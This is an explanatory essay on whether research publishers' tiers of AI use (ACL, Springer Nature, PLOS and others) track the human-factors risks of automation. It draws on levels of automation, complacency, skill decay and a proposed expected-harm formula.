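# Do tiers of AI use capture the risk of AI in research and other knowledge work?

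## What do levels of automation, complacency and skill decay mean?

Human factors combines engineering and psychology to study how people work with machines. Much of the field concerns automation in cockpits, control rooms and factories, where a machine does a task and a person supervises it. A *level of automation* is a step on a scale from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. People who supervise machines tend to develop two problems: *complacency*, which is checking the machine too little, and *skill decay*, which is losing an ability through lack of practice.

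A similar arrangement now exists in research and other desk work. A scientist asks an AI model to polish a paragraph, find papers, analyse a dataset or suggest a hypothesis, and remains responsible for the result. Publishers, conferences and universities increasingly govern this by *tier of use*. A policy groups uses of AI, such as copyediting or idea generation, and sets a rule for each group. The tiers look much like levels of automation. It is harder to tell whether they also track the dangers that human-factors researchers found, and the answer depends on what levels of automation, complacency and skill decay mean.

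### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers of automated plants often regarded the human operator as unreliable and tried to remove him. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that these designers still left the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and take over, or call someone who can, when it is not. She argues that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

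An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with few actions and the output settles smoothly, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has only been watching an automated process may have become a novice again by the time he has to take over. Something has usually gone wrong with the process by then, so he needs more skill than average and a lighter workload.

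Mental skills have the same weakness. People retrieve knowledge easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only by applying what they know and seeing whether it works. Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to work this out, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so. Bainbridge also reported a concern about later generations of operators, because the former manual operators supervising the first automated plants relied on skills that their successors could not be expected to have.

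Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance since 1950 indicate that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log is a traditional remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse problem is that monitoring is what Bainbridge called an impossible task. The computer is used because it can decide faster, and on more factors, than a person can, so the person cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to reject a decision if it was not good enough to make it. A researcher who asks a model for a statistical analysis that she could not have done herself is in much the same position.

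Automation can also hide its own faults. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow drift holds the readings steady until the drift is too large to correct, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". In desk work, an invented reference in perfect citation format is hard to notice because it looks like a real one.

She mostly recommended practice, either a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, time on a simulator. This led to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

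*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that machines had become faster and more reliable but Bainbridge's ironies remained. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define such an irony as a solution that increases the problem, and they extend the idea to the usual remedies, training and procedures. This matters for AI policies because they are procedures too. Bainbridge did not estimate how much automation it takes before the trouble starts, which would require a scale for measuring automation.

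### Ten levels

A scale already existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how the work changes as a computer takes over more of it. Their ten levels are best known in the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave them, which Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces. In paraphrase:

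1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
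10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

At level 5 the system acts only if the person agrees, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own, and the person at most finds out afterwards. A writing assistant that proposes one rewording and leaves the author to type it in is at level 4. If it makes the change when the author clicks "accept", it is at level 5. A phone that corrects a word and then marks the correction is at about level 7.

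Not every scale has ten levels. Gawron also describes a five-level scale that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995, which runs from no automation through decision support to full automation. Some aircraft operators, Gawron notes, recognise only three levels: flying by hand, flying on autopilot for short periods, and flying for hours with the flight-management computer engaged. A bigger limitation of the ten-level scale is that it describes only one decision. It doesn't specify who gathered the facts behind the options or who worked out what those facts meant.

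### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the work a machine might do into four *stages of automation*: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, and the ten-step list applies to the third. Take a hospital patient who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

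| Stage | At a low level, the machine... | At a high level, the machine... |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | shows every reading of pulse, temperature and blood pressure | shows only the readings that it ranks as abnormal |
| Information analysis | plots the readings over time for the doctor to interpret | reports that the patient has sepsis |
| Decision and action selection | lists the antibiotics that could suit the patient | settles on one drug and one dose |
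| Action implementation | pumps the drug at a rate that the nurse sets | starts the pump and adjusts the rate without the nurse |

The stages are partly independent. A hospital could fully automate diagnosis and leave treatment entirely to the doctor, or do the reverse, and a single number from one to ten could not describe either arrangement. But later stages rely on earlier ones. If the monitor filters out an important reading, the doctor is still free to choose the treatment but does so with a mistaken view of the patient's condition. So a person can keep the final decision and appear firmly in control without catching an error from an earlier stage.

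The model was meant for designers. Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) summarise it in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*. A designer picks a level of automation for each stage, then considers the likely harmful effects on people, which include complacency, lost skill and a poorer grasp of the situation. The designer next considers how reliable the machine is and how serious a bad outcome would be, adjusts the level, and repeats the process. On this view, high levels are acceptable even for decisions if nobody has to step in when the system fails and there is time to respond.

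Ordinary workplaces do not seem to follow the plan closely. Niehaus and colleagues analysed a 2019 German telephone survey that asked employees how often technology gave them instructions, for instance about the next work step. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the average for information and communication technology was 2.28. They conclude that a substantial part of automation happens at the decision stage, while people carry out the decisions. The survey is rough evidence for this, since a prompt on a screen may pass on a manager's decision.

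Researchers also compare whole systems for the same task by their *degree of automation*, which combines stages and levels. Later stages and higher levels both count as more automation. When one system has the higher level and the other has the later stage, there is no agreed way to decide which is more automated.

### What happens to the person

Complacency here means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. It is sensible to stop checking a calculator's addition, which is almost never wrong, but an author who stops opening the papers that an AI tool cites is complacent if one in twenty citations has been wrong so far. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Office workers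 face these conditions on most working days.

*Automation bias* is following wrong machine advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. An editor shows both forms if she accepts a grammar tool's change from "causal" to "casual" and then overlooks a missing "not" because the tool underlined nothing. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, and some researchers would merge the two. Complacency concerns how much a person checks, whereas automation bias shows up in the person's mistakes.

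*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening in the task, what it means and what comes next. An analyst has it if she knows that the cleaning script dropped forty rows, that those rows were for the oldest patients, and that the average age in the next table will be too low. A person is *out of the loop* when they have lost this grasp because a machine has been doing the work. An office manager is out of the loop if an AI assistant has handled his emails with a supplier for a month and he doesn't know what was agreed.

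Being out of the loop may go unnoticed until the automation stops working. *Return-to-manual performance* is how well a person then does the task alone, such as how well a translator works when the translation software is down. It is central to the *lumberjack effect*, the claim that more automation improves routine results but makes results worse when the automation fails.

The translator might perform poorly that morning for more than one reason. She may be out of the loop on this particular document, which an hour of reading would fix. Or she may be suffering from skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, like an accountant who once built forecasts by hand and can no longer find the broken formula in one. A trainee who has only ever used the assistant would fail the same test because he never acquired the skill. Bainbridge worried about both skill decay and skills that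 are never learned. The difference matters because the accountant may recover the skill with some practice, while the trainee needs to be taught from the beginning.

*Verification cost* is the time and expertise needed to find out whether an AI output is right. It is low for a spelling correction and can be very high for a proof or a data analysis, where a proper check may mean doing the work again. Bainbridge cites a 1980 report in which performance got worse with computer help, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. When checking adds that much work, people have an obvious reason to skip it.

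### An expression for the risk

These terms describe causes. To compare one use of AI with another it helps to have a quantity, and a simple one will do:

expected undetected harm = *N* × *p* × *m* × *c*

Here *N* is the number of outputs, *p* is the chance that each is wrong, *m* is the chance that the responsible person misses a given error, and *c* is the harm from a missed error. Multiplying *N*, *p* and *m* gives the expected number of *oversight failures*, meaning AI errors that the responsible person does not catch before others rely on them. Complacency, automation bias and the effort needed to verify outputs all raise *m*.

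The share of the work a model does doesn't determine how much harm its errors cause, as some invented figures show. A research group has a model reformat 5,000 references a year. The model gets 1% wrong, the group misses 80% of those errors, and each missed error wastes half an hour of a reader's time. That makes 40 oversight failures and 20 lost hours. The group also has the model run 20 data analyses, of which 10% are wrong, and misses half of the errors, which makes one oversight failure. If that failure wastes 20 hours of other people's time, the two tasks do equal harm. If it instead leads another laboratory to waste 2,000 hours on a project based on the false result, the analyses do a hundred times as much harm as the reformatting.

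The terms also depend on each other. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 4% to 1%, but its users come to trust it and miss 80% of errors instead of 20%. The share of outputs that are wrong and uncaught stays at 0.8%. If the most serious errors are also the hardest to spot, multiplying the average *m* by the average *c* gives too low a figure.

The expression omits the hours that people spend on checking. It also describes a single point in time, so it misses slow effects such as skill decay. A group that hands all its statistics to a model may see no change in any of the four terms this year. Some years later, nobody in the group can recognise a bad analysis, and *m* has risen even though the tool and the rules are the same. The group has also lost the ability to do the work itself, which is a harm even if every output was correct.

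A tier is a good guide to risk only if it predicts the terms in this expression. Someone who knows that a use of AI counts as "copyediting" or "idea generation" should be able to estimate, at least roughly, how many outputs there will be, how often they will be wrong, how often people will miss the errors, and how much harm a missed error will do.

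## How do research rules sort AI use into tiers?

People who write AI policies for research have different aims. Some want to settle who deserves credit for an idea. Others want another laboratory to be able to repeat the work, or readers to know how a paper came about. Most are not trying to predict how often authors miss errors. These different aims lead to different tiers, so the same use of AI can rank near the top of one scheme and trigger no requirements in another.

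### The ACL ladder

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is a scientific society for people who work on the computer processing of human language. Its *Policy on AI Writing Assistance* (ACL, 2023), which came out soon after ChatGPT, described six kinds of AI use, from polishing an author's wording to supplying both the ideas and the text. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) kept the six kinds but changed some of the rules. ACL approved the latest revision in September 2025.

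| Step | Example | Rule in 2023 | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language help | A model smooths a finished paragraph | No disclosure | No disclosure for proofreading tools |
| Short-form input | A keyboard suggests the next few words | No disclosure | No disclosure |
| Literature search | A chatbot lists papers on sarcasm | Authors read and discuss the papers, and cite accurately | Authors cite accurately and thoroughly |
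| Low-novelty text | A model drafts the explanation of a standard method | Authors say where the text is and convince reviewers that someone checked it | The same |
| New ideas | A model suggests the question that the paper studies | ACL suggests acknowledging the model and looking for the idea's sources | Authors disclose the use and look for earlier work |
| New ideas and new text | A model proposes an argument and writes it up | ACL discourages the use, but authors may argue their case to reviewers | ACL states only that a model cannot be a co-author |

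The steps rise with the model's share of the paper's content, mainly because of concerns about who deserves credit. ACL expected submissions to be the original work of their named authors, and thought that a model's ideas most likely came from other people. Anyone who contributes both the ideas and their execution would normally be a co-author, but a model cannot be one.

ACL also did not want its volunteer reviewers to have to look for machine errors and plagiarism on top of their usual work. It added a question about writing assistants to a checklist that every author had to fill in, to make authors reflect. No answer could trigger automatic rejection, and ACL published the answers with the accepted papers.

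ACL warned that even at the lowest tier, authors who are not fluent enough may not notice when the polished text no longer matches what they meant, and that simpler but more accurate English might serve them better. Suppose an author writes "we could not find an effect in this sample" and the model returns "the treatment has no effect". A fluent author would probably catch the change, but someone who asked for help because her English is weak might not. The tier depends only on the task, so it does not reflect this difference between authors in the chance of missing an error, *m* in the expression above.

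Cahill and colleagues left this warning out. They also narrowed the exemption, which had covered tools that only assist with language, to tools that only assist with proofreading. It is now unclear whether an author has to report using a model to rephrase whole paragraphs.

ACL has no separate tier for data analysis. In 2023 it handled code outside the tiers and asked authors to acknowledge coding assistants, for instance in a file that accompanies the code. Reviewers did not have to check that code. A model could therefore write the script that produces every number in a paper without moving the paper to a higher tier. The current tiers have the same gap, although a general rule that authors disclose AI-generated content may cover some of these cases.

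### Preparing a manuscript or doing the research

Several publishers distinguish between using AI to prepare a manuscript and using it in the research that the manuscript reports. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), which comes from a trade body for academic publishers, covers only manuscripts. It lists nine activities:

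- refining the language
- drafting text
- translating the manuscript
- tidying the presentation of data
- making illustrative images
- plotting data
- tidying code
- finding references
- passing off AI output as real research data

The list doesn't rank AI uses into tiers, so drafting is no higher than plotting. The STM Association leaves publishers to decide what to permit and what authors must declare, though it repeats two recommendations from its 2023 guidelines: authors need not disclose language refinement, and publishers should prohibit passing off AI output as real data. The classification can draw fine distinctions, covering a chatbot that finds papers for the reference list but not one that finds papers to help plan the study.

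The classification is meant to make AI use transparent. Schoenenberger, McNeice and van Rossum, who worked on it, explain in *Classifying AI Use in Manuscript Preparation* that authors did not know what to declare, reviewers did not know what was acceptable, and readers could not tell how much AI had contributed. A shared vocabulary helps with these problems, but it does not rank the activities by risk.

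In its *Policy on Authorship* (2023), the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes journals and runs conferences in computer science, required authors to disclose any content they had created with generative AI. The policy exempted basic spelling, grammar and translation software, and ACM expected to revise it as the line between such software and generative AI blurred. By June 2026, when the commentary *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) discussed the change, ACM had stopped requiring disclosure of AI use in writing altogether.

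*Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from SIGCSE TS, an ACM conference on computing education, reproduces the new text. Authors must describe in detail, in the methods section, any use of AI in the research itself, including study design, data collection, coding, analysis, and any chart that bears directly on the conclusions. They don't have to report that a model drafted the whole paper, but they do have to report a short script it wrote for one important chart.

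This rule mainly serves reproducibility, since other researchers cannot repeat an analysis without knowing how the authors did it. For bad writing, ACM instead holds authors accountable and can reject or retract a paper over problematic content, whether a person or a model produced it.

Elsevier, another large publisher, still asks authors to disclose when they use AI to make substantive changes to sentence structure, organisation or content, but not when they use it for basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks (Zhang, 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*). It also asks authors who used AI in the research to describe that use in the methods section in a reproducible way.

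PLOS, a nonprofit publisher, also updated its AI policy in 2026. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) introduced the changes to that journal's readers on 2 December. Under the rules in PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice*, authors need not report using AI to improve language. PLOS recommends but does not require that they report using it for translation. They must report analysis code that AI helped to write.

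PLOS requires authors to disclose which AI tool they used, what they did with it, which parts of the work it affected, and how they evaluated the validity of its outputs. PLOS gives trust as its main reason. The explanation of how authors checked the outputs also gives reviewers some information about *m*, which the name of a task does not, but this information is limited because an author can describe a check that would not have caught the error.

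Some journals don't sort AI use into tiers. A new rule at two medical journals, *JCI* and *JCI Insight*, requires every published paper to include an AI disclosure statement. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), who describe the rule in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, want readers to know what the tools did and see no reason to penalise authors for using them. An international project is also developing a common standard for such statements. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026), from the World Conferences on Research Integrity, gives transparency and reflection as the aims and warns against box-ticking and punishment.

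Disclosing AI use doesn't show reviewers how closely to check the work. In February 2026, The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, published a table that divides research into ten stages and gives each one a rule for declaring AI use and a level of scrutiny for editors and reviewers. Writing, editing and translation need neither a declaration nor scrutiny. Study design needs a brief declaration and moderate scrutiny, while data cleaning, statistical analysis and code get high scrutiny. The reasons are mostly about reproducibility. Data cleaning, for example, gets high scrutiny because it materially affects the results.

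### Risk levels and core work

Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, says that it sorts uses by risk. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), which dates from August, has three levels for authors, reviewers and editors alike:

| Level | Meaning | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | AI helps with expression, organisation or efficiency and does not influence judgement | Polishing language, comparing methods, cleaning data | Authors may do it, and disclosure adds trust |
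| Amber | AI may influence interpretation, but people keep control | Extensive copy editing, recommending a statistical test, finding patterns in exploratory data | Authors may do it if they check the output and disclose the use |
| Red | AI replaces human judgement, or the use is opaque or breaches confidentiality | Fabricating results, delegating peer review, presenting AI hypotheses as human-derived | Prohibited |

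Green uses may still need a declaration. Springer Nature's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* tells authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing.

Green uses are supposed to be "likely to be reversible and verifiable", which comes close to a test of how much work the output takes to check. Not all the examples meet that test. Data cleaning is green here, but The Scholarly Kitchen places it under high scrutiny. The cleaning script in the previous section, which dropped forty rows for the oldest patients, would be a green use. An analyst who kept the original file could reverse the mistake, but would have to notice it first.

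The red level groups dangerous uses with dishonest ones. Hiding that a hypothesis came from a model doesn't make it more likely to be false, though it does deprive reviewers of a reason to look more closely. Red also covers breaches of confidentiality, which can do harm even if every output is correct. So the colours reflect several kinds of risk, not only the risk of missing an error.

*AI in Research* (Electv Training, 2026), a framework hosted by the University of Huddersfield, combines seven stages of research with five bands of AI use instead of giving each task a single rank. At the writing stage, language editing is in the second-lowest band, drafting sections from a person's notes is in the second-highest, and generating substantial text that stays in the final manuscript is in the highest. Each stage also has its own risks and checks. For analysis, the risks include undetected errors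 and spurious patterns, and the checks include independent validation. The framework is guidance on transparency and risk, and higher bands need more checking.

Some Chinese journals separate core work from auxiliary work. Yue (2026) reports in *多家期刊发布AI使用规范* ("Several journals issue rules on AI use") that *Consumer Economics* requires authors to carry out the research design, theory, argument, data analysis and conclusions independently. They may use AI only for auxiliary tasks such as literature search, proofreading, formatting and polishing, and must disclose the tool and what they used it for. The journal's stated aims are research integrity, publication quality and preventing leaks of information. ACM, by contrast, lets authors use AI in an analysis if they describe it.

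European law contains a similar exemption for minor tasks. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk AI systems, including many that employers use for hiring, schools for grading and banks for credit decisions. Article 6(3), as the EU adopted it in 2024, takes a system in one of these areas out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing a decision. The exemption applies to systems that do one of the following:

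- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the style of a finished document
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating files

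A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

Article 6(3) does not govern how scientists write papers, but its structure is a useful comparison. Classification under the Act depends first on the area of use and then on the task, so it takes account of the possible harm, *c* in the expression, from the start. Most research tiers are based only on the task, so "data cleaning" falls in the same tier for a study of typefaces and a trial of a heart drug. Both the Act and the research policies are based on the assumption that preparatory work is usually minor, which can be wrong, as with the hospital monitor that filtered out an important reading.

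### Where do ideas belong?

The schemes disagree most about ideas. Suppose that a chatbot suggests the question a paper goes on to study.

| Scheme | What follows |
|---|---|
| ACL, in Cahill and colleagues | Authors disclose the use and look for earlier work |
| The Scholarly Kitchen | Authors declare nothing, and reviewers apply no extra scrutiny |
| Elsevier, in Zhang | Generating ideas is ordinary help with a manuscript, which authors mention in an AI declaration |
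| *Springer Nature journal policies* | Authors may use AI to test a research question, but may not present its hypotheses as human-derived |
| PLOS | Authors disclose the use, and the hypotheses they report must represent their own ideas |
| *Vocational and Technical Education*, in Yue | Authors may not have AI pose the research question in their place |

The STM Association has no category for ideas. ACM's list of research uses begins with a project's design and methodology, and authors could reasonably disagree about whether that includes the original research question.

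ACL and The Scholarly Kitchen are furthest apart on disclosure because one is concerned with credit and the other with reproducibility. The Scholarly Kitchen argues that brainstorming does not affect reproducibility, and that responsibility lies in the final design and execution. If a chatbot suggests testing whether caffeine helps people remember names, another laboratory can repeat the experiment without knowing about the chatbot. ACL was worried about the person who had the idea first. A student may have proposed the same experiment in a thesis that was in the model's training data, and she deserves a citation even if the experiment works.

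Both positions make sense on their own terms, but neither helps an editor judge how likely the idea is to be bad, or whether the authors would notice if it was. The phrase "own ideas" is also hard to apply, because a researcher could honestly call a hypothesis her own after taking it from a model, thinking about it for a month and coming to believe it.

### Ladders for AI that does science

A different set of scales ranks AI systems and workflows. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, uses five levels, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses six. King worked on Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them.

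| Level | *AutoResearch AI* | King |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do all the scientific work | AI performs only the calculations or searches that people request |
| 1 | AI helps with search, brainstorming, drafting and light analysis | AI performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset |
| 2 | AI carries out substantial parts of the work, and people verify them | AI links several tasks, and people repeatedly select and approve |
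| 3 | AI leads, and people handle exceptions | AI runs and analyses experiments within a fixed question |
| 4 | AI does research from start to finish without routine human help | AI pursues its own smaller questions within a broad field that people choose |
| 5 | (no such level) | AI chooses important problems and invents concepts and methods |

Both scales are for describing and comparing systems, and neither ties its levels to rules for authors. They can also assign different levels to the same work. Writing and running a substantial analysis is level 1 for King if it is one bounded task, but level 2 in *AutoResearch AI* because the AI executes the work.

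*AutoResearch AI* puts brainstorming near the bottom of its scale, beside literature search, whereas ACL puts new ideas on its second-highest step. The rankings again differ because the scales have different purposes. Autonomy scales rank uses by who controls the work, and a researcher who asks a model for ten ideas and picks one is still in control. But the model may have supplied the most original part of the paper, so this use ranks high on ACL's ladder, which is based on who contributed.

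*AutoResearch AI* also places The AI Scientist at level 2, the same level as coding assistants, because people still have to judge whether the results are valid. The AI Scientist generates an idea, runs computational experiments and writes the paper. To reach level 3, a system must produce scientifically credible work without routine human checks, however many steps it can carry out in sequence. A laboratory that stops checking The AI Scientist's papers doesn't move it to level 3, because the level describes how much checking the system needs.

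Systems at the same level can differ greatly in how far anyone has confirmed their results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) rated nine of the published research systems it examined at L4, the level for systems that feed their results back into new experiments. Seven of the nine feedback loops were mechanical re-runs. The developers of another system claimed that its loop validated results, but nobody outside had checked. Only one system had external validation, and it was built before today's language-model agents. The ratings are uncertain, because two raters agreed less often about autonomy than about whether developers had released materials such as code.

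King wants researchers to report autonomy separately from reliability (how often errors occur and how severe they are) and from risk (the possible consequences of failure or misuse). He notes that important discoveries could come from systems at level 3, and that the work of systems at level 5 could be wrong or unimportant.

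## Do the tiers line up with the levels of automation?

The scales for AI scientists mostly rate whole systems. The human-factors scales rate one decision at a time and separate four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. To compare the human-factors scales with research tiers, one has to work out which stages the AI performs in a use such as copyediting, and how much say the person keeps.

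### Five uses, stage by stage

Suppose an author gives a draft to an editing tool that rewrites it and marks every change. The tool reads the text, finds a clumsy sentence, picks a new wording and puts it in, so it works at all four stages. On the ten-level scale for decisions it is at level 7, because it makes the changes and then always shows them to the author. The author can still undo each change. A chatbot that returns a new version with no changes marked is at level 8, because the author finds out what changed only by asking or by comparing the two versions.

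A literature summary stops at an earlier stage. A researcher asks whether caffeine improves memory, and the tool finds 80 papers, discards 65 and reports what the other 15 found. That is a high level of automation at both information stages, much like the hospital monitor that shows only the readings it ranks as abnormal. The ten levels describe choices of action, so the summary can't be placed on that scale. The researcher still decides what to cite, what to believe and what to study next, but she hasn't seen the 65 discarded papers. A tool at a lower level would list all 80 with their sample sizes and results and leave the interpretation to her.

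Code for data analysis is harder to place, because one script contains many decisions. Say a researcher asks for code to test whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The script analyses information for the study, but the model also chooses the methods when it writes the script. If she reads the script and runs it herself, the model is at level 4, since it suggested one option. A coding agent that runs the script once she approves is at level 5, and one that runs it unprompted and reports back is at level 7.

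But one line in the script drops every patient with a missing reading. If she approved the script without noticing that line, the model was in effect at level 8 for the choice of which patients to count. She knowingly kept only the decisions about whether to run the script and what to conclude. Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, adapt the ten levels to generative AI and give a similar example. Code for an economic model may run without errors, but someone still needs to check that it contains the right assumptions about the market.

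A model that lists ten research ideas ranks much lower on this scale. It offers options, and the researcher picks one or none. Level 3 fits this better than level 2, which requires a complete set of options, because nobody could list every possible research question. The model carries nothing out, though it may have searched and analyzed the literature first. The scale works best for choices among known options, such as which antibiotic to give. It does not measure the work of thinking of an option, which is often most of the work in research.

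An end-to-end agent does nearly everything. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research in mathematics and machine learning, describes how the researcher brings an idea and outlines a plan, including the goals, constraints and approaches already tried. The agent then runs one experiment after another for hours or days without waiting for human input, following rules such as changing one variable per experiment, and delivers a report at the end. According to the guide, the agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan lacks detail.

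Such an agent works through all four stages repeatedly, at level 7 or above. If it runs 200 experiments and reports on 12, the researcher must either ask about the other 188 (level 8) or rely on the agent to mention whatever matters (level 9). She still controls the question and the plan, and she decides whether to believe the report. Ding and colleagues rate judgment (who decides whether a result is new and valid) separately from initiative and execution, because a system can take over research tasks without taking over scientific judgment.

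| Use | Stages the AI performs | Level | What the person still decides | Step on ACL's ladder, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyediting, changes marked | All four, for wording | 7 | Which changes to undo | 1 |
| Literature summary | Acquiring and analysing information | High at both stages, with no number for decisions | What to cite and conclude | 3, or 4 if the summary goes into the paper |
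| Data analysis code | Analysis and decision, plus action if it runs the code | 4 to 7, with some hidden choices at 8 | Whether to use the script and what the results mean | None |
| Ten research ideas | Decision, by offering options | 2 or 3 | Which idea to pursue, if any | 5 |
| End-to-end agent | All four, repeatedly | 7 to 9 | The question, the plan and whether to accept the result | 6, if it supplies ideas and text |

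### Where the two orders disagree

The end-to-end agent ranks near the top of both scales, but the other uses rank differently on each. The editing tool chooses and makes hundreds of changes by itself, yet it is in ACL's lowest tier. The list of ideas is in the second-highest tier, even though the researcher makes every choice.

An author could object that the editing tool hasn't acted, since nothing happens until she submits the paper. On that view, the rewritten draft is one large suggestion that she approves, which puts the tool at level 5. Both descriptions are defensible, because one treats each sentence as a separate decision and the other treats the whole paper as one. But the levels are based on who has the formal say, which is little evidence that the person used it. If she accepted 200 changes with one click, her approval of the whole paper is a weak safeguard.

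The levels also don't measure how much a decision affects the work. An editing tool that changes "which" to "that" and an agent that drops a control group can both be at level 7. Tiers like ACL's account for this better because they are based on how much the AI contributes to the paper.

Even experts can find it hard to say what level a system is at. A second rater re-coded ten research systems for Ding and colleagues, working only from abstracts, and agreed with the first rater on the autonomy level of half of them. Ordinary chatbot use is probably no easier to rate. A researcher might ask for ten ideas, reject nine, have the model rework the tenth and argue with it for an hour. It isn't obvious what level that is. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, note that levels of automation are contentious partly because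 they do not describe how the person and the machine interact. They treat a long exchange in which each round builds on the last as a separate mode, which they call collaboration.

One partial remedy is to rate each task separately. *ZGCM-1* (2026), written by the developers of a language model, rates their own work this way, on a scale where L4 means that AI plans and executes independently within objectives that people set. Running experiments reached L4. Designing the model's architecture was at L2 and never went above L3. The paper concludes that describing autonomy per task is better than giving the whole workflow one level.

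*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends similar reporting by AI companies, with levels from AL0 to AL5 for each category of AI research task. Anthropic has already reported that overall, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work and does not operate fully autonomously in any part that the company measured. An overall share can't show whether that 26% consists of running experiments or choosing what to study. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also recommends that companies flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. A policy that is applied to tasks one by one could miss this, since each task might seem acceptable by itself.

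### What degree of automation can rank

Degree of automation combines stages and levels in one ranking, so it might seem to offer a way to put all five uses in order. It rests on three postulates, which apply when everything else is equal:

- A higher level counts as more automation.
- A later stage counts as more automation.
- A combination of higher levels and more automated stages therefore also counts as more automation.

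For example, some tools help a reviewer screen the abstracts of several thousand studies to decide which to include in a literature review. A tool that hides irrelevant-looking abstracts is more automated than one that moves them to the bottom of the list, because it has a higher level of automation at the same stage. A tool that suggests which studies to exclude is more automated than one that only helps to interpret each abstract, if their levels are comparable, because choosing is a later stage than analysing. A tool that filters, interprets and excludes without asking the reviewer is more automated than any of these.

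Of two other tools, one states flatly what each study found, without showing how it reached that reading, and leaves every decision about which studies to include to the reviewer. The other gives her the figures to interpret, then offers a few possible decisions. The first tool has a high level of automation at an earlier stage, and the second has a low level at a later stage. The first therefore ranks higher under the postulate about levels, and the second ranks higher under the postulate about stages.

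Settling this would require knowing how many levels one stage is worth. That takes a scale with measured distances, but the postulates give only an order, like finishing places in a race. The researchers who set out the postulates call this case impossible to rank and have no confidence that anyone can build such a scale.

The literature summary and the list of ideas are such a pair. The summary has a high level of automation at the information stages, and the list has a low level at the decision stage. Even if both tools did the same job, nobody could say which was more automated.

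A bigger obstacle is that the two tools do different jobs. The ranking compares systems that do the same task, usually within one experiment. Copyediting and idea generation start from different material, produce different things and take different skills to judge, so other things are not equal and the postulates don't apply. The mismatch with ACL's ladder is therefore narrower than it first looks. The editing tool has more control over its decisions than the idea generator has over the choice of idea, but the two tools have no overall order of automation that the ladder could have reversed.

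The ranking can still compare tools within a tier. "Copyediting" covers both a tool that underlines a weak sentence and one that rewrites the whole draft. A tier based on the task treats them alike, although the second automates much more of the work.

Idea generation tasks also differ in how much checking they need. Doshi and Moore compare a study of people who used AI ideas to write stories with a study of entrepreneurs who received AI advice. The story writers could use or ignore the ideas without checking them, and the least creative writers gained most. Among the entrepreneurs, who needed to judge whether the advice was sound, the best performers gained most. Doshi and Moore suggest that the need for checking may explain the different results, although the studies also differed in other ways. In both, AI supplied ideas and people chose what to do with them, so the two cases would have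 the same tier and the same level of automation. Doshi and Moore therefore treat the need for checking and the authority to decide as separate dimensions of a task.

### An example with numbers

In many technical fields, risk means the probability of a bad event multiplied by a measure of its severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety introduced this usage to risk analysis. A common measure of an accident's severity is the number of people killed. Research errors have no such obvious unit of severity, but the expression for expected undetected harm, *N* × *p* × *m* × *c*, works in the same way. It can be used to compare different tasks, while degree of automation cannot.

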